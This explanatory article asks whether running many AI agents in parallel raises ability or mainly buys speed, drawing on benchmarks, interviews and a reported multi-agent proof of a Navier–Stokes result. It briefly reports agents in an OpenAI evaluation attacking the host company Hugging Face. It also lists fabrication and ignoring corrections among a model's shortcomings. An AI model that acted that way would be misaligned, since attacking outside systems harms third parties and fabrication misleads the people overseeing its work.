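# How far running more AI agents in parallel closes gaps in what AI can do

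## Running agents in parallel, and what would count as closing a gap

Running AI agents in parallel means having several copies of one AI model work simultaneously on one task, most often a programming task. Groups range from two or three agents to about 10,000. The practice has spread quickly since 2025. Some of the people who build and study these groups think a group can do things none of its members could do alone, while others think it mostly does what one agent would have done, but sooner and at a higher price.

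### Agents, harnesses and verifiers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Software carries out the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. This repeats for minutes or days. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue about agents, distinguishes agents from chatbots by who controls the work: a person directs each step of a chatbot's work, while an agent breaks the request into subtasks and chooses its tools itself.

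A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Everything an agent has learned about its task since it started, including the files it has opened and the output of its commands, must fit in this window. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8 describes agents with windows of 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. A task of several days produces more text than that. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary and so loses detail.

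The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its instructions and tools, stores its notes, carries out the compaction and delivers any messages between agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. A verifier is an automatic check that scores an attempt, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. With a verifier, a harness can pick the best of a hundred attempts without anyone reading them.

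Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a model as a single data file holding trillions of numbers, and the agent around it as ordinary software. Copies are easy to run because the model is a file that use does not change. An operator who wants another worker starts another session and pays for the computing time, without having to recruit or train anyone. The copies start with identical abilities but do not produce identical work, because a model picks each token partly at random, and a small early difference can lead two agents to take different approaches.

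### Three ways to arrange ten agents

Ten agents might be given the single job of writing a program that converts word-processor files into web pages. A test suite pairs each of 1,000 sample files with the correct page, and the score is the number of files the program converts correctly.

In the simplest arrangement, which engineers call best-of-N, each of the ten agents writes a whole converter in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without seeing the others' work. When the time is up, the test suite scores all ten converters and the harness keeps the best, say one that gets 780 files right. The agents can't confuse one another because they never communicate, and an extra attempt can't lower the best score. But the method discards the other nine converters, so if one agent has worked out nested tables and another has worked out footnotes, their work is never combined into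 a program that handles both.

A managed team divides the job instead. One agent, the manager or orchestrator, reads the task, gives tables to one worker, footnotes to another and images to a third, and assembles the results. The manager's other duties vary. In one set-up that Anthropic tested, its only tool is one that starts workers, and it must wait until all of them have finished. In another, it works on the task itself while up to four workers run alongside. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built managed teams whose workers communicate only with the manager. For the converter, the risk is in how the parts are divided, because a footnote inside a table may be given to two workers or to none.

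A flat team has no manager and no assigned parts. Each of the ten agents has the whole task and works on a converter, and all of them read and write to a shared log or forum. When one agent discovers why nested tables fail, it posts the fix with its new score, and the other nine can use it. In the flat teams that Wang and colleagues ran, agents began to tag their posts with words like WIN and FAIL, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such quick copying can also end the search too early, so Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, told each agent in their flat teams to claim a numbered slot, declare an approach unlike those already taken, and adopt a colleague's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

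Real groups often mix these forms. Anthropic's "fixed-agent team" has three or five peers with the same tools and the same view of the task, but one of them coordinates and submits the final answer. Wang and colleagues then ran ten flat teams of ten side by side and used a verifier to select the best team's work. "Swarm" is the popular word for any large group of cooperating agents, however it is organised.

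### Four things that "more agents helped" can mean

Suppose one agent needs 10 hours to finish the converter and a team of ten needs 2. The team is five times faster, but it uses 20 agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour), twice as many as the single agent.

Whether the nine extra agents helped depends on what we hold equal. The team finishes the converter eight hours earlier than the single agent. After 2 hours the team has a finished program and the single agent has perhaps a fifth of one, so anyone with a two-hour deadline should prefer the team. With a budget of only 10 agent-hours, the single agent is the better choice, because it would finish, while ten agents would get one hour each and, if they progress steadily, stop halfway. The single agent does finish, so the team produced nothing that one agent could not.

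Experiments have turned up all four kinds of result. The same result sooner is what Anthropic mostly found on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch. On 166 such tasks a team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times faster than a single agent. Later in the run the curves flattened and converged. The team spent more tokens on the way. (The times are partly calculated, from token counts at fixed speeds plus the measured running time of the tools, so that busy servers would not distort the comparison.)

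Teams of agents often get a better result than a single agent in a fixed time, but this alone is weak evidence that they close a gap, because the team has usually used far more agent-hours. Wang and colleagues gave agents 12 hours on a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100. One agent averaged 52.1, and a flat team of ten averaged 79.0 using ten times the agent-hours. The best of ten independent agents reached 69.1, so part of that gain doesn't require teamwork.

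Teams of agents have a harder time beating a single agent when both get the same total compute, and they do not always succeed. On the same machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours with two cooperating agents working for 6 hours each. Going from 6 to 12 hours raised the single agent's average only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas adding a second agent raised it by 5.4 points. This result comes from one task and one model. Park and colleagues got the opposite result in a puzzle game. When they split one agent's allowance of moves equally among five agents, the five did worse than the single agent, apparently because each had too few moves to explore.

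A capability gap here is a task that a single agent fails, or does clearly worse than a skilled person, even with ample time. In the strict sense, parallel agents close a gap only if they reach a result that one agent never reaches, however long it runs. The best candidate so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. Park and colleagues ran 64 single-agent trials of one game, LP85, and none cleared all its levels. Flat teams of five cleared them all in 65 percent of 20 trials. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had, still peaked at a 10 percent success rate per level, while the teams held 90 percent through the fifth level.

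No number of failed trials proves that an agent would never succeed. At 95 percent confidence, zero successes in 64 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6 percent. But five independent agents with that rate would produce at least one success only about 21 percent of the time, far below the teams' 65 percent, so luck and repetition do not explain their results on this game.

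The gap also depends on the model. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it was weak enough at these games to leave room for improvement, and they note that newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. A team can thus close a gap that a single agent running a later model closes alone. The team's result is still real, but a claim about what "one agent" cannot do is incomplete without the name of the model, the harness and the time allowed.

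### From repeated attempts to thousands of agents

The question grew out of a wider discovery that a trained model gives better answers when it can spend more computation on each one. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the change came in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Another way to spend more computation was to have a model attempt the same problem many times. Wang and colleagues recount that in the same year, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, grows with the number of attempts.

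Longer reasoning has to run one step after another, a drawback that repetition doesn't have. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that money and time both limit longer reasoning. If a model reasons for three weeks, an experiment on it takes at least three weeks. Brown's group was also working on agents that cooperate and compete by then.

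Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, described running several coding agents at once, usually on separate jobs such as trying out a library or fixing a warning message. Willison had doubted the idea because a person must review the code, and one agent already wrote it faster than a person could read it, but found that jobs needing little review were worth handing over. Gergely, in *New trend*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reported that only senior engineers seemed to be making parallel agents work. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had cut back on using them, telling Gergely that "it's only so much my mind can review!" When one person both manages the agents and verifies their work, that person's reading speed limits how many agents they can use.

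The groups of 2026 no longer depend on a person in that position. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, came with a feature that plans a task and starts hundreds of sub-agents in one session. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* puts their number at 1,200 and reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board. Leaders emerged according to which agents had found out what, although nobody had designed the group to work that way. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. In October, One Useful Thing's essay *The Dot and the Swarm* withdrew its author's earlier prediction that people would have to work out how to organise groups of agents much as they build companies.

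Then in September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. OpenAI had not run the same problem with fewer agents, so the result could not show which kind of help the agents had given. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a sceptical essay published the following month, Naam insists on separating solving problems faster from solving harder problems, a distinction the announcement did not make.

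### The weaknesses at issue

Four weaknesses of single agents come up repeatedly in this dispute, and there is no reason to expect adding agents to help equally with all of them.

Long tasks strain an agent's context window, and an agent does not learn from its work as an employee does. Its earlier findings survive only in notes, which the harness may or may not show it later. Each agent has its own context window, so Understanding AI suggests that splitting the work among several agents could be an elegant way around the limit. But each agent then sees only part of the work, and somebody has to fit the parts together.

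Reliability is a separate problem, because an agent may be able to do a task and still fail it most of the time. On another of the ARC-AGI-3 games, a single agent succeeded in 9.4 percent of trials and a flat team of three in 90 percent. That is a very useful gain even though, strictly speaking, a single agent already had the ability. Some failures are more systematic than random. Anthropic lists fabrication, ignoring corrections and skipping easy checks among the shortcomings of Opus 4.8 compared with human researchers. Extra copies help only with mistakes that some of the copies avoid.

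Novelty means finding an approach that is not a variation on familiar ones. More agents can try more variations, but Naam doubts that adding agents helps much when a problem needs a new concept. Cooperation may even make new approaches less likely. In the forum posts that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

Taste is the judgement of which working design will be easiest to live with, which research question is worth a month of work, or whether a story is any good. Pathways AI rates current models below the level of an intern in many areas of judgement, even within software engineering, where they are strongest. Tests rarely measure taste. In every experiment above where a team did well, the agents had a score to aim at, and Wang and colleagues concede that without a verifier, picking the best team would become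 a separate problem.

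## The view that more agents are a new way to raise ability

People who expect the most from agent teams see them as a third way to make AI more able. Developers first trained larger models on more data. From 2024 they also let trained models reason for longer before answering. On this view, they can now increase the number of agents that work together. Noam Brown, who contributed to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and now works on the company's multi-agent systems, has argued for this view publicly since 2025. He has also given some of the best reasons to be cautious about it.

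### Why one agent is not enough

The argument begins with reasoning models. In *Noam Brown*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Brown said that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think, just as a student does better on an exam with five hours than with five minutes. The model uses the time to work through cases, rule some out and build on what it has found. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) argued that developers had room to spend more on this thinking, because training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

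However, a single agent can use only a limited amount of computation. A hundred times as much thinking takes it about a hundred times as long, and Brown points out that nobody wants to wait three years for a response. Its one context window also fills up on a long task. Adding agents eases both limits. Brown accepts that a group is less efficient than one agent, because no member has all the context, but he calls using a group a very effective way to use more computation if developers do it well.

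The last step in the argument is a forecast that developers will be able to raise ability by running more agents. If agents can learn to divide up work themselves, a developer doesn't have to design a new organisation for every task and group size. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI researchers and outside observers have called this a new scaling law. The evidence doesn't yet justify that name, because a scaling law is a measured relationship between performance and the resources spent, and OpenAI's published measurements stop at about 16 agents.

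Brown had made a bolder argument in a June 2025 interview with Latent Space. Cavemen had the same anatomy as people today, but they didn't make semiconductors or go to the moon. Brown argued that the difference is that billions of people have since cooperated, competed and built up a civilisation over thousands of years. He called today's AIs "the cavemen of AI" and said that billions of them working together for long enough could produce things far beyond what any AI can do now. This is a claim about ability and not just speed, because a lone caveman with unlimited time would presumably not have built a nuclear reactor. But it depends as much on building up knowledge over a long time as on the number of agents, so a run of a few days can't confirm it.

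Brown said in the same interview that extra thinking also has limits. A model needs a certain level of ability before more reasoning helps, just as a pigeon would get no better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. Running many agents below that level in parallel presumably wouldn't help either. More thinking also doesn't help with some factual questions, such as a person's date of birth, which a model without web access either knows or doesn't.

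Brown also did not expect agents to reach superintelligence just by competing with one another, the way Go programs surpassed people by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of training converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Brown warned that the same training in mathematics, which is not such a game, could produce very odd behaviour.

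### Keeping each agent's context small

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) bases much of its case for teams on the limits of the context window. Its main example is Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent delegates parts of a research question to other agents. On Anthropic's internal research test, it scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent and used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI thinks many such gains come from the extra tokens. It argues that a single agent could not have used them as effectively, because models handle very long contexts poorly and long stretches of similar code can confuse a model even when they fit in its context window.

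Separate contexts also save memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, so an agent that does five unrelated subtasks in a row still holds data from the first four in memory when it reaches the fifth. All this is plausible, but the Claude Research comparison does not show how a single agent would have scored with 3.75 times its usual tokens.

Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, takes the argument further on behalf of Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Lin pictures a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A single agent has to visit every leaf while keeping track of the goal and its current position. Lin thinks this is why agents drift on long tasks, either losing the larger plan while they concentrate on one piece or doing the piece badly while they hold on to the plan. Cursor's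 swarms divide the work between planners, which never write code, and workers, which never plan. This keeps a planner's context free of detail and lets a worker devote its whole context to one narrow job. Lin suspects that the swarms scale more because each agent has less to keep in its context than because the agents work in parallel.

Cursor has not tested that hypothesis directly. Its main experiment compared an old swarm with a new one, and it graded its single-agent runs only informally. If Lin is right, though, the case for running many agents at once is weaker, because the ability would come from dividing up the context. A harness could start the planner and the workers one at a time, each with a fresh context window, and get much the same program more slowly.

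### Training agents to cooperate

Most multi-agent systems have been managed teams with a fixed organisation. *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026) translates a part of the Patel interview in which Brown discussed the drawbacks. The sub-agents usually can't talk to one another, even when one has found something that another needs. A sub-agent that doesn't understand its assignment must either stop work to send back a question or guess and risk doing the wrong job. Designers can let sub-agents contact one another directly, but this makes the system much more complicated.

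In 2025 Brown had already complained that many multi-agent methods were too "heuristic" and ignored the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that, in the history of AI, general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Epoch AI applied the lesson to Claude Research, for which Anthropic's instructions specified the roles of particular agents and how many to start for a given kind of question. Epoch AI expected better training to make such rules unnecessary, as it had with "let's think step by step", a phrase that users once added to their prompts. It thought agents would decide how many helpers to start, how to divide the work and how to settle conflicts, because they would know most about the task.

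Reasoning models did not work well with other agents at first. According to Understanding AI, Brown said this was because developers had trained them to reason alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed inclined to work alone. OpenAI then began to train some models among other agents and to encourage them to reach goals together. Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. He attributed the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, and did not say what else had changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the cooperative training contributed and how much any stronger model would have achieved without it.

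The resulting system has little built-in structure. An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. OpenAI provides only this and a few similar operations. Brown said that complex cooperation emerged from this, much as it does among people working together over the office chat program Slack. When Patel asked about the hierarchies that had appeared, including something like middle managers, Brown replied that the agents had come up with the organisation themselves. But OpenAI had given them some starting guidance on sensible ways to communicate, and they had learned a good deal about organisations from human writing.

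The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 suggested that such habits carry over to new settings. OpenAI was evaluating the agents there separately. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员* that Brown suspects they cooperated anyway because every peer they had met in training was cooperative.

In Brown's view, OpenAI first offered the public a true multi-agent system with GPT-5.6. Its "ultra" mode runs four agents in parallel by default, and users can ask for more. OpenAI wrote in its preview of the model that ultra "goes beyond the capabilities of a single agent", but it also said the subagents were meant to speed up complex work. At release, OpenAI promised stronger and faster results in return for more tokens. One Useful Thing gives a small example of how little organising a user now has to do. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra in ultra mode, started three agents when asked for essay ideas, and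 thirteen when the request also sketched three teams in a few sentences.

Agents have worked together less smoothly in other settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and replies, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank. Cooperation is easier for a group of copies that are all trying to solve the same equation.

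### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest demonstration so far is a mathematical proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the equations of fluid flow that engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. This settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

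OpenAI began the effort on 1 September with an internal model that was still in training and that it described as already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

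Early on, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. They proved that a smooth flow can break down there too, even with no external force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later the researchers used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on in new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

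The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and to verify it.

To solve the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Patel likened this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. That averages 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents, or 65 times the 200,000-token window of the Claude agents described earlier. Each agent sent an average of about 270 messages, roughly three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message. On these averages, the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning and little on talking to each other.

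At the same pace, a single agent would take about a century to write 130 billion tokens. It might need far fewer, since it would not duplicate the work of thousands of others, but even one percent of the total would take about a year. Getting the proof within a week therefore seems to require this many agents.

The run is weaker evidence that agents can organise themselves. One Useful Thing calls the coordination structure "remarkably thin", and it was thin for a group of 10,000. But people at OpenAI made some of the most consequential decisions of the week. They chose which versions of the problem each group would attack, recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and arranged for ideas to pass between groups.

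### How much credit the agents deserve

Understanding AI quotes Brown telling Patel about the proof: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown said the proof succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained a very powerful general model that could work for a long time and think in parallel. He said multi-agent methods got more credit than they deserved because they were new and eye-catching.

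Brown had based his own forecasts on the progress of models. 许 reports his estimate that each year models could solve math problems that would take a human mathematician about ten times as long as those of the year before. Models had gone from five-second school problems to olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. On that trend, he had expected them to solve a Millennium problem in about 2028.

OpenAI cannot check the figure of 10 percent without a run on fewer agents, and Brown allowed that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. Runs of this size cost too much to repeat with different numbers of agents. Brown suggested measuring groups of 64, 128 and 256 agents to establish a trend, though he thought it would still be very hard to say exactly what 10,000 agents add over 1,000. OpenAI's multi-agent team took part in the company's gold-medal effort at the 2025 International Mathematical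 Olympiad. Epoch AI similarly could not tell whether the multi-agent method or an easier than usual set of problems explained that result.

A percentage is an awkward way to divide the credit. With a weaker model, 10,000 agents might have found nothing, and a single agent using the stronger model might have found the proof only years later. If so, OpenAI needed both the stronger model and this many agents to have a proof in September 2026, and Brown's remark is best read as a judgement about which was harder to get.

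The gains OpenAI has measured are mostly in speed. Brown said, in the passage 林 translated, that on some benchmarks four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and that 16 show a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. He considers web research extremely easy to divide among agents and mathematics fairly easy, but guesses that 10,000 agents would help little with writing a novel. None of this establishes that a group can do something no member could do alone. More direct evidence for that comes from much smaller groups. For example, Park and colleagues used teams of five agents to clear a grid game that no single agent finished.

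## The view that more agents mainly buy speed

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, concludes from the tests so far that more agents solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as a team grows and may stop altogether.

This conclusion grew out of Naam's earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That essay did not look closely at running millions or billions of AI researchers at once, and its sequel examines whether such numbers could make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* builds a related limit into the theory, a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel.

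### A ladder of diminishing returns

Almost everyone in this dispute expects the hundredth agent to add less than the second. They disagree about how much less, and Naam arranges the possible answers in order.

At the top, output grows faster than the number of agents, or in step with it. Ten agents that do ten unrelated jobs get through ten times the work of one, which is a linear return. Next come power laws, in which N agents produce N^λ times as much as one agent and λ is less than 1. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/λ) times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.5 that means 4 times as many, with 0.2 it means 32 times, and with 0.1 it means 1,024 times. For a group as large as OpenAI's, the exponent makes an enormous difference:

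| Exponent (λ) | Agents needed to double one agent's output | Output of 10,000 agents, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 2.5 times |

Logarithmic returns are worse in the long run than any of these. Multiplying the number of agents by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. If ten agents score 5 points more than one on some test, a hundred score 10 points more than one, and 10,000 score 20 points more. The next 5 points take another 90,000 agents.

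In the weakest case, each tenfold increase in agents adds less than the one before. If the first adds 5 points and each later one adds half as much as the last, 10,000 agents score 9.4 points higher than a single agent, and no number of agents can reach a 10-point lead. Returns can also keep diminishing without such a limit. Naam interprets the clearest results from larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse, but he admits that the data are thinner than he would like and that the returns may change.

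Test scores are an imperfect measure of a team's ability. Because a benchmark stops at 100 percent, scores must eventually level off even if the team's ability keeps growing steadily. A rise from 80 to 90 percent looks twice as big as a rise from 90 to 95, yet each halves the number of failures. A plateau is therefore stronger evidence of a limit in the agents when scores are still well below 100 percent.

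### What Anthropic measured

Much of the evidence for the speed view comes from Anthropic's system cards for its models. The ProgramBench comparison for Opus 4.8 fits the view best, because the team of three was faster but finished with about the same score as the single agent. Each of the three peers worked in its own copy of the code, exchanged changes through the version-control system Git and could use up to 1 million tokens. Anthropic scored the unfinished work every 100,000 tokens. A managed team, limited to four helpers at a time, also reached a given score sooner than the single agent, but its lead was smaller than that of the three peers.

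Higher scores on the test were probably possible. In a separate evaluation, a single Opus 4.8 agent passed 79 percent of the tests in one session of up to 1 million tokens, and 88 percent when it worked for five such sessions.

Results for Opus 5, released in July, fit the speed view less neatly. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 about 2.2 times faster than one agent. But the managed team, which now had no cap on helpers, took the lead late in the run and got the highest final score. (Anthropic ran these tests on a pre-release configuration and says they are useful for comparing arrangements, not as absolute scores.)

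These figures also imply that λ, the exponent for speed, is roughly 0.5, both for three agents working 1.8 times as fast and for five working 2.2 times as fast. That is at the low end of the 0.5 to 0.7 range that Oxford researcher Toby Ord, quoted in Understanding AI, estimated for swarms of an OpenAI model. If λ stayed at 0.5 for larger teams, working ten times as fast would take about 100 agents and ten times as many agent-hours.

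Teams did more for the final score on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. A single Opus 4.8 agent with a limit of 10 million tokens answered 84.3 percent correctly. Five peers with a limit of 1 million tokens each answered 85.4 percent correctly in a fifth of the time. The difference is about 14 questions and could be luck. A managed team whose lead only started workers and waited for them reached 88.5 percent, about 53 questions more than the single agent, which is less likely to be luck. However, that lead had no token limit. Each round also took as long as its slowest worker, so the team with the highest score did not save the most time.

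Anthropic also sorted the questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. On questions those models always got right, five agents were no faster than one, probably because coordination used up the time saved by working in parallel. On harder questions, which the earlier models failed more than half the time, the team was typically about three times as fast as one agent. This speedup alone doesn't mean the team could answer questions a single agent couldn't.

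With Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 93.6 percent on BrowseComp, against 90.5 percent for the best single-agent run. The gain is only 3.1 points, but it removes about a third of the single agent's failures. Teams of five and ten were 5.6 and 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a 10-million-token limit, so the second five agents saved almost no further time. The team of five may have been more than five times as fast because each member could work through only a tenth as many tokens in sequence as the single agent, which could have shortened the team's runs.

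The best single-agent run with Opus 5 also beat the best Opus 4.8 team, at 88.5 percent, although the two cards' set-ups differ somewhat. An operator could have gained as much by waiting two months for the next model as by assembling a team. The introduction to Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion raises a similar doubt about how much the argument over swarms matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

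Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, covers much larger teams. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and that gains beyond ten were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

This is close to what Naam would predict for the step from 10 agents to 100. The step from one to ten is harder to interpret. If a single agent also catches up eventually, the other nine only saved time. Understanding AI reports that the teams of 10 and 30 caught up, but does not report this for the single agent.

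### When speed counts as ability

People who expect more from teams of agents can accept most of these results and still dispute that more agents add only speed. Understanding AI argues that speed can be traded for capability on some tasks, so the two may not be so different.

The point is clearest when there is a deadline. Someone who needed an answer within two hours would have got a much better one from 100 copies of Opus 5.5 than from ten, even though the ten would have caught up later. A company that has to repair a security flaw before attackers find it gains little from a repair that arrives a week too late. Work without a formal deadline still has a practical time limit, because few people would pay for a run that lasts decades.

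Speed can also improve AI indirectly, because agents that run AI experiments sooner may make the next model more capable, even though they do not improve themselves. The time saved depends on how long the experiments take, since a larger team still has to wait for them to finish.

The reply is convincing for problems that a single agent would eventually solve, but not for problems it would never solve, because a team that only works faster would get stuck at the same point sooner. Naam already grants that speed is useful, so the disagreement is about the second kind of problem. Brown, too, credits the Navier–Stokes proof mainly to the model.

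### The view that it depends on the task

Sometimes a team saves no time. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two models on building 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as the lead of a team with up to five helpers at a time, at two effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. Other agents then clicked through each application to test it, and the score was the share of tests it passed.

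| Model and effort | Score, one agent → team | Cost per app, one agent → team | Median time, one agent → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 min |

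Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort is statistically significant. The other results do not rule out a modest benefit. For Opus at maximum effort, for example, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Vals AI ran each set-up once, and the scores around 90 percent left limited room for improvement.

Both leads had the same short instruction to split the work, delegate it, and then integrate and verify the result, but they organised their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel helpers within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams took longer than a single agent. Most of the extra cost came from context. Each helper has its own context, containing the specification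 and its work so far, and the harness resends it to the model at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million.

Spending the same money on something other than extra agents could often have produced better results. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, though it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. One Opus agent at medium effort did about as well as Sol's maximum-effort team for less than half the price.

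Vals AI concludes that the value of a team of agents depends on the model, the task and the budget. This is one version of an intermediate view, which holds that neither "more ability" nor "more speed" describes the effect of adding agents in every case. Understanding AI reports on tests by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Epoch AI stresses that agents have to avoid interfering with one another and benefit from sharing which approaches look promising.

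On the intermediate view, the effect of adding agents depends on whether they can divide the work and whether they can check it. A team that can only divide the work may finish sooner, but mistakes can stay hidden until someone joins the parts. If the work can be checked but not divided, extra agents can still make separate attempts and keep the best one. Teams should do best when both are possible, as on BrowseComp, where agents can follow different leads and each can compare a possible answer with the clues in the question. A web application is also easy to divide into parts such as a database and an interface, but many faults appear only where those parts meet.

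This view is plausible, but "it depends" can explain almost any result after the fact. The task can't be the whole explanation in the Vals AI test, because the same 50 applications produced a clear gain in one pairing and no clear gain in the other three. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* compares the skill of dividing work to the job of a human manager, who finds it difficult to break a complex application into pieces that many engineers can build at once. A better model may easily divide a task that today's lead agents divide badly, so which tasks suit teams may change as models improve.

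### Where the three views part

On all three views, a team can finish sooner and usually costs more. The views differ on where any further gain comes from. Cooperation adds little if picking the best of many separate attempts already achieves most of what a team does. But if agents that share their findings reach results that one agent never reaches even with ample time, Brown is right that teams can add ability as well as speed.

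People also disagree about how far teams can grow. That depends on how much of a job must happen in sequence and how much time agents lose to coordination, especially when hundreds of them write one large program. Copies of the same model may share mistakes, which a vote among more copies would not correct. It is also unclear what extra agents contribute to work that no test can score, such as fiction.

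The views differ most on AI research, where forecasts of very rapid progress depend on much higher returns from extra researchers than Naam thinks the experiments support.

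## Independent attempts: what repetition and selection can achieve

A team of agents must outperform best-of-N to show that cooperation helps. Best-of-N works only if at least one attempt succeeds and the harness selects a successful one.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p, whatever happens in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one of them succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

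| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Coverage with 100 attempts | Coverage with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, a hundred independent copies of it have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred copies have only about a 1 percent chance. If the model can't do the task at all, the chance stays at zero however many agents run.

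*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One of its tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues where each project's own tests can check a solution. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent in a single attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6 percent of the set for about $11, while single attempts with the stronger GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

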